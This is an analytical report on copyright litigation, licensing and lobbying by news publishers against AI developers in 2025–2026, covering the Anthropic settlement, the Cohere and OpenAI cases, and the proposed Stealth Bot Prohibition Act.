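Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued more fully for a view similar to Coffey's in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025). Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and could have kept litigating, he argued, so its willingness to settle may show a lack of confidence in its fair use defence. He saw power shifting towards content owners. AI developers may prefer to negotiate as defeat in court becomes more likely, he wrote, and some have already signed licences with large content companies.

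Barnett may be right about the general direction, but this settlement is weak evidence for it. Anthropic had good reason to doubt its defence on the pirated copies, because Alsup had already rejected it, but the company had won on training. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that in its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic still defends its acquisition and use of training data as fair use, while warning investors about copyright liability. The company is acknowledging a legal risk, but not an obligation to pay creators.

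The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) says the settlement shows that downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale "carries a hefty price tag", but acknowledges that it resolves only claims about Anthropic's past conduct. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid that price by scanning second-hand copies, which earn the author nothing. By comparison, Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* noted that HarperCollins had agreed a licence at $5,000 per book, shared between author and publisher. A company that trusts Alsup's reasoning has little legal reason to pay such a fee, though it may still do so in case other judges disagree with him.

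The settlement also set no precedent. Martínez-Olguín decided whether the terms were fair to the class, not whether AI companies owe anything for training. Some objectors had asked for a licensing scheme, for Anthropic's models to credit their sources, or for an end to training on scanned books. She said these requests were beyond the settlement's scope. The settlement therefore did not include the clear rules Coffey wanted.

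One feature of the agreement does support Coffey's argument. The plaintiffs released their past training claims along with their piracy claims, so Anthropic also paid to end any appeal against the training ruling. Some of the $1.5 billion may therefore have been payment for training, although the agreement does not divide the sum, and a company that had already won on that issue would probably not have paid much for it. The settlement also had a drawback for the Alliance, which believes that Alsup's analysis was flawed, because it removed the Ninth Circuit's chance to correct that analysis in this case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, on the opposite side of the debate, had predicted much the same loss.

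News publishers also cannot easily repeat what the authors did. Most news articles are on the publishers' own websites, so a developer seldom needs a pirate library to get them. A publisher can also claim statutory damages only for work it registered in time. The licensing deals that publishers had negotiated themselves were more relevant than the Anthropic settlement as evidence of a "growing recognition" that news is worth paying for.

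## Lawsuits, licences and lobbying after the rulings

News publishers had settled on most of their strategy before either San Francisco judge ruled. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On February 13, 2025, another group of publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. The News/Media Alliance's *Archive for litigation* names The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Forbes Media, The Guardian and McClatchy among the plaintiffs. It also lists a brief supporting the music publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against Anthropic in *Concord*, which the Alliance submitted well before its 2026 filing in that case.

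The Alliance's lobbying and licensing also began before the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings, so these early efforts cannot have been responses to them. On March 14, 2025, the Alliance asked the Trump administration to respect intellectual property, support voluntary licensing and promote transparency in its coming AI Action Plan, according to WNA News' *News/Media Alliance urges responsible AI innovation by protecting intellectual property rights* (2025). It was also supporting state bills on AI transparency and planning a federal one. That spring, hundreds of publishers ran advertisements urging Washington to make technology companies pay for content, and the Alliance announced a licensing agreement with the AI company ProRata.

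### Why news cases differ from book cases

A reader usually buys a book once, while a news site earns money from repeated visits, through advertising and subscriptions. If a chatbot's answer gives people what they wanted from an article, the publisher may lose the visit even if the answer copies none of the article's sentences.

News plaintiffs also allege that chatbots repeat their articles word for word or nearly so. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that such copies of their work reached users, and the experts in *Kadrey* could extract only short fragments.

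RAG is the largest difference because it can involve copying the same article several times. A publisher can object when a crawler collects the page, when the product passes an excerpt to the model, and if the answer repeats the article's wording. None of these steps is training, and because they happen each day with new articles, a developer could not resolve the matter with a single payment for a fixed list of works, as Anthropic did with books.

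In their complaint against Cohere, the publishers allege that the company copied their articles to train its Command models, copied more of them through RAG, and gave users whole articles, long passages or summaries close enough to replace the originals. They also want to hold Cohere responsible for infringement by its users. A separate trademark claim concerns fabricated articles that Command generated and attributed to the publishers. The publishers made all these claims four months before the June rulings, so the rulings did not cause news publishers to start suing over RAG and output.

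Cohere asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claims about summaries, users' infringement and trademarks, but did not challenge the training claim at that stage. Judge Colleen McMahon denied the motion on November 13, 2025. Cohere had argued that its summaries took only facts, but McMahon found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also took protected expression.

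McMahon's opinion is a modest win for the publishers, because at this early stage she did not decide whether their examples are typical or whether Cohere has a fair use defence. But it gives publishers a way around one of their problems with *Bartz*. Alsup had dismissed the harm from rival "summaries of factual events" because he assumed that those summaries would not infringe. A publisher that can show that a summary infringes does not need to argue market dilution. This will not help when a chatbot takes the facts and rewrites them thoroughly, which developers can presumably train their products to do.

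### What the rulings changed

A lawyer for The New York Times said both rulings helped its case against OpenAI. Both opinions give some support for that view. Alsup said that infringing output would have made *Bartz* a different case, and the Times alleges that kind of output. Chhabria thought that dilution would often defeat fair use and that news might be especially vulnerable to it.

The contrary view, that the rulings weaken any claim based on training alone, also seems correct. Two judges found training highly transformative and refused to count lost licence fees, so a publisher with no evidence about output or its own market would have to persuade the next judge that both were wrong. The two views are compatible, since the Times is suing over both training and what ChatGPT does afterwards.

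The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made much the same distinction. In October 2026 it asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI litigation. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The foundation has no news business to protect, so its argument about RAG is more persuasive than the publishers' own.

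The rulings had less effect on which law applies. The OpenAI and Cohere cases are both in Manhattan, where trial judges must follow Second Circuit precedent but may follow or reject the San Francisco rulings by Alsup and Chhabria. Second Circuit precedent includes *Fox News v. TVEyes*, which helps publishers with RAG, and the Google Books case, which helps OpenAI with training.

The clearest practical change is that the publishers' joint briefs in *Concord* and *Mosaic* cite the kind of studies that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked.

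### Where the cases stood in early December 2026

The Third Circuit's September ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* supports the Alliance's position that copying to build a direct competitor is not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves described unusually good evidence of competition: Ross advertised against Westlaw by name, charged similar prices and won over some of its law firm customers. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, argues that the ruling should also concern generative AI companies facing lawsuits. Developers of general chatbots will reply that Ross's tool was not generative. Ross has indicated that it will seek a new appellate hearing (MediaPost, *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight*, 2026) and reportedly also intends to go to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors, *ROSS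 Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court*, 2026).

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training Claude and in its output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Lee heard the motions on October 21 without ruling (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026), and no decision is known. At a daylong hearing, she suggested that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get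 clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). If she rules on each category separately, the decision could help news publishers even if Anthropic wins on training. In the music publishers' second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the claims but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

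*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* does not yet support either side. Judge Charles Breyer's court moved the summary judgment hearing, which will be held by video, from October 30 to December 18, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

**The OpenAI cases.** In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar suits by authors and news publishers to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, Hendrix reported. The Alliance filed one with ProPublica, the National Newspaper Association and the National Press Photographers Association, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI and Microsoft,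 telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

The news plaintiffs argue that neither training nor RAG is fair use. They also deny giving OpenAI an implied licence (permission a court infers from conduct), according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI answers that training was transformative and that its expert found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one chat in 830,000. If the sample is representative, verbatim copying is rare and does little to replace newspapers, though a billion chats would still contain about 1,200 examples. The figure is less useful against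 a complaint about summaries, because a summary can follow an article closely without being verbatim.

A lot of money depends on the fair use ruling. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, Rijo reported. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, that would be $8.1 billion if every article qualified and counted separately, which OpenAI would surely dispute. Stein is not known to have ruled on fair use yet.

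Judge McMahon's opinion in Advance Local Media v. Cohere supports the publishers on close summaries but does not decide whether AI training infringes copyright. There is no known ruling on Cohere's fair use defence.

### Licensing

The Alliance counts more than 100 AI licences, and it has negotiated two licensing agreements for its members, one with ProRata and one with Bria, which builds generative AI on licensed material. Both are opt-in, because the Alliance does not own its members' articles and each publisher must decide whether to accept the terms. The agreements are probably most useful to small publishers, which a large AI company would have little reason to approach individually.

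The count shows that AI companies will pay for some content, but not that the law requires them to. Matthew Sag, a law professor, made this objection to Stein in October 2026, arguing in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licences granting access or avoiding litigation do not establish a broader market, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Alliance replies in the joint *Mosaic* brief that the existing deals prove the market is real, but this does not establish what the buyers are paying for.

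OpenAI included Sag's brief in its published selection of 20 supportive briefs, but Hendrix lists him among those supporting neither party. He also accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances, which leaves news publishers some room to argue that it applies to them.

Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, described a growing market for AI inference, the stage at which a trained model answers questions. Buyers set the price because publishers have little leverage. Meanwhile, data brokers resell scraped material in a trade worth an estimated $1 billion, but newsrooms receive hardly any of the proceeds.

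If Sag is right that many licences are payments for access, publishers could respond by controlling access better. An AI company that cannot fetch new articles has a reason to pay for them, whatever a court decides about training. But a publisher can refuse or charge only the crawlers it can recognise, and the Alliance's main campaign in Congress in 2026 addressed this problem.

### Lobbying in 2026

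The White House published its AI legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws and consider further protection for intellectual property, but to leave fair use to the courts, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). In the News/Media Alliance's statement, Coffey welcomed the framework and agreed with its "clear recognition" that publishers' intellectual property rights must be respected.

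Coffey was responding to one half of a compromise, the framework's statement that the works of creators and publishers must be respected. The framework also says that AI "must be able to make fair use of what it learns", as MediaPost's *What White House AI Policy Means For Advertisers* reported. The Justice Department's later brief for OpenAI showed that fair use mattered more to the administration in court. The proposal to override state laws was also awkward for the Alliance, which had been supporting state bills, although a single national rule would suit publishers if it were strong enough.

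The Alliance put most of its effort into the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, with Democrat Valerie Foushee as lead cosponsor (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*). A crawler would count as a stealth bot if it entered a site without first disclosing its identity and the intended use of the content, such as search, AI training or RAG. The bill's two main prohibitions would bar people from using such a bot in a way likely to damage or burden a website, and from disguising a bot as a human visitor for use with generative AI (Stan, 2026, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*). The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of their residents.

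The bill would let publishers tell a search crawler, which sends them readers, from one that collects articles for a chatbot, and then block or charge the second. The records might also help in court, since a publisher could show which articles a company had fetched and why. But the bill would not decide whether training or RAG is fair use, or make anyone buy a licence. A company could apparently comply by identifying its crawler honestly and then copying whatever the site let it reach.

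In late September the Alliance organised a trip to Washington, where executives from more than 300 news publishers lobbied for the bill. Stan reported that the chief executives of Condé Nast and USA Today Co were among them. Five states had proposed similar rules by then, and New York had passed its own Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June. The federal bill would not affect rights under other federal or state laws, so publishers could use it without giving up their copyright claims.

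On October 20 the Alliance also led 63 international media organisations in a letter asking Australian politicians to reject a proposal that would let AI companies train on copyrighted material, according to Editor and Publisher's *Dozens of international media organizations back Australian creatives*. Unlike the stealth bot bill, the proposal would directly settle the question of training, and against the publishers.

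Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, introduced the stealth bot bill in the Senate in November, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*. The News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) announced support from 131 organisations on November 18. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.
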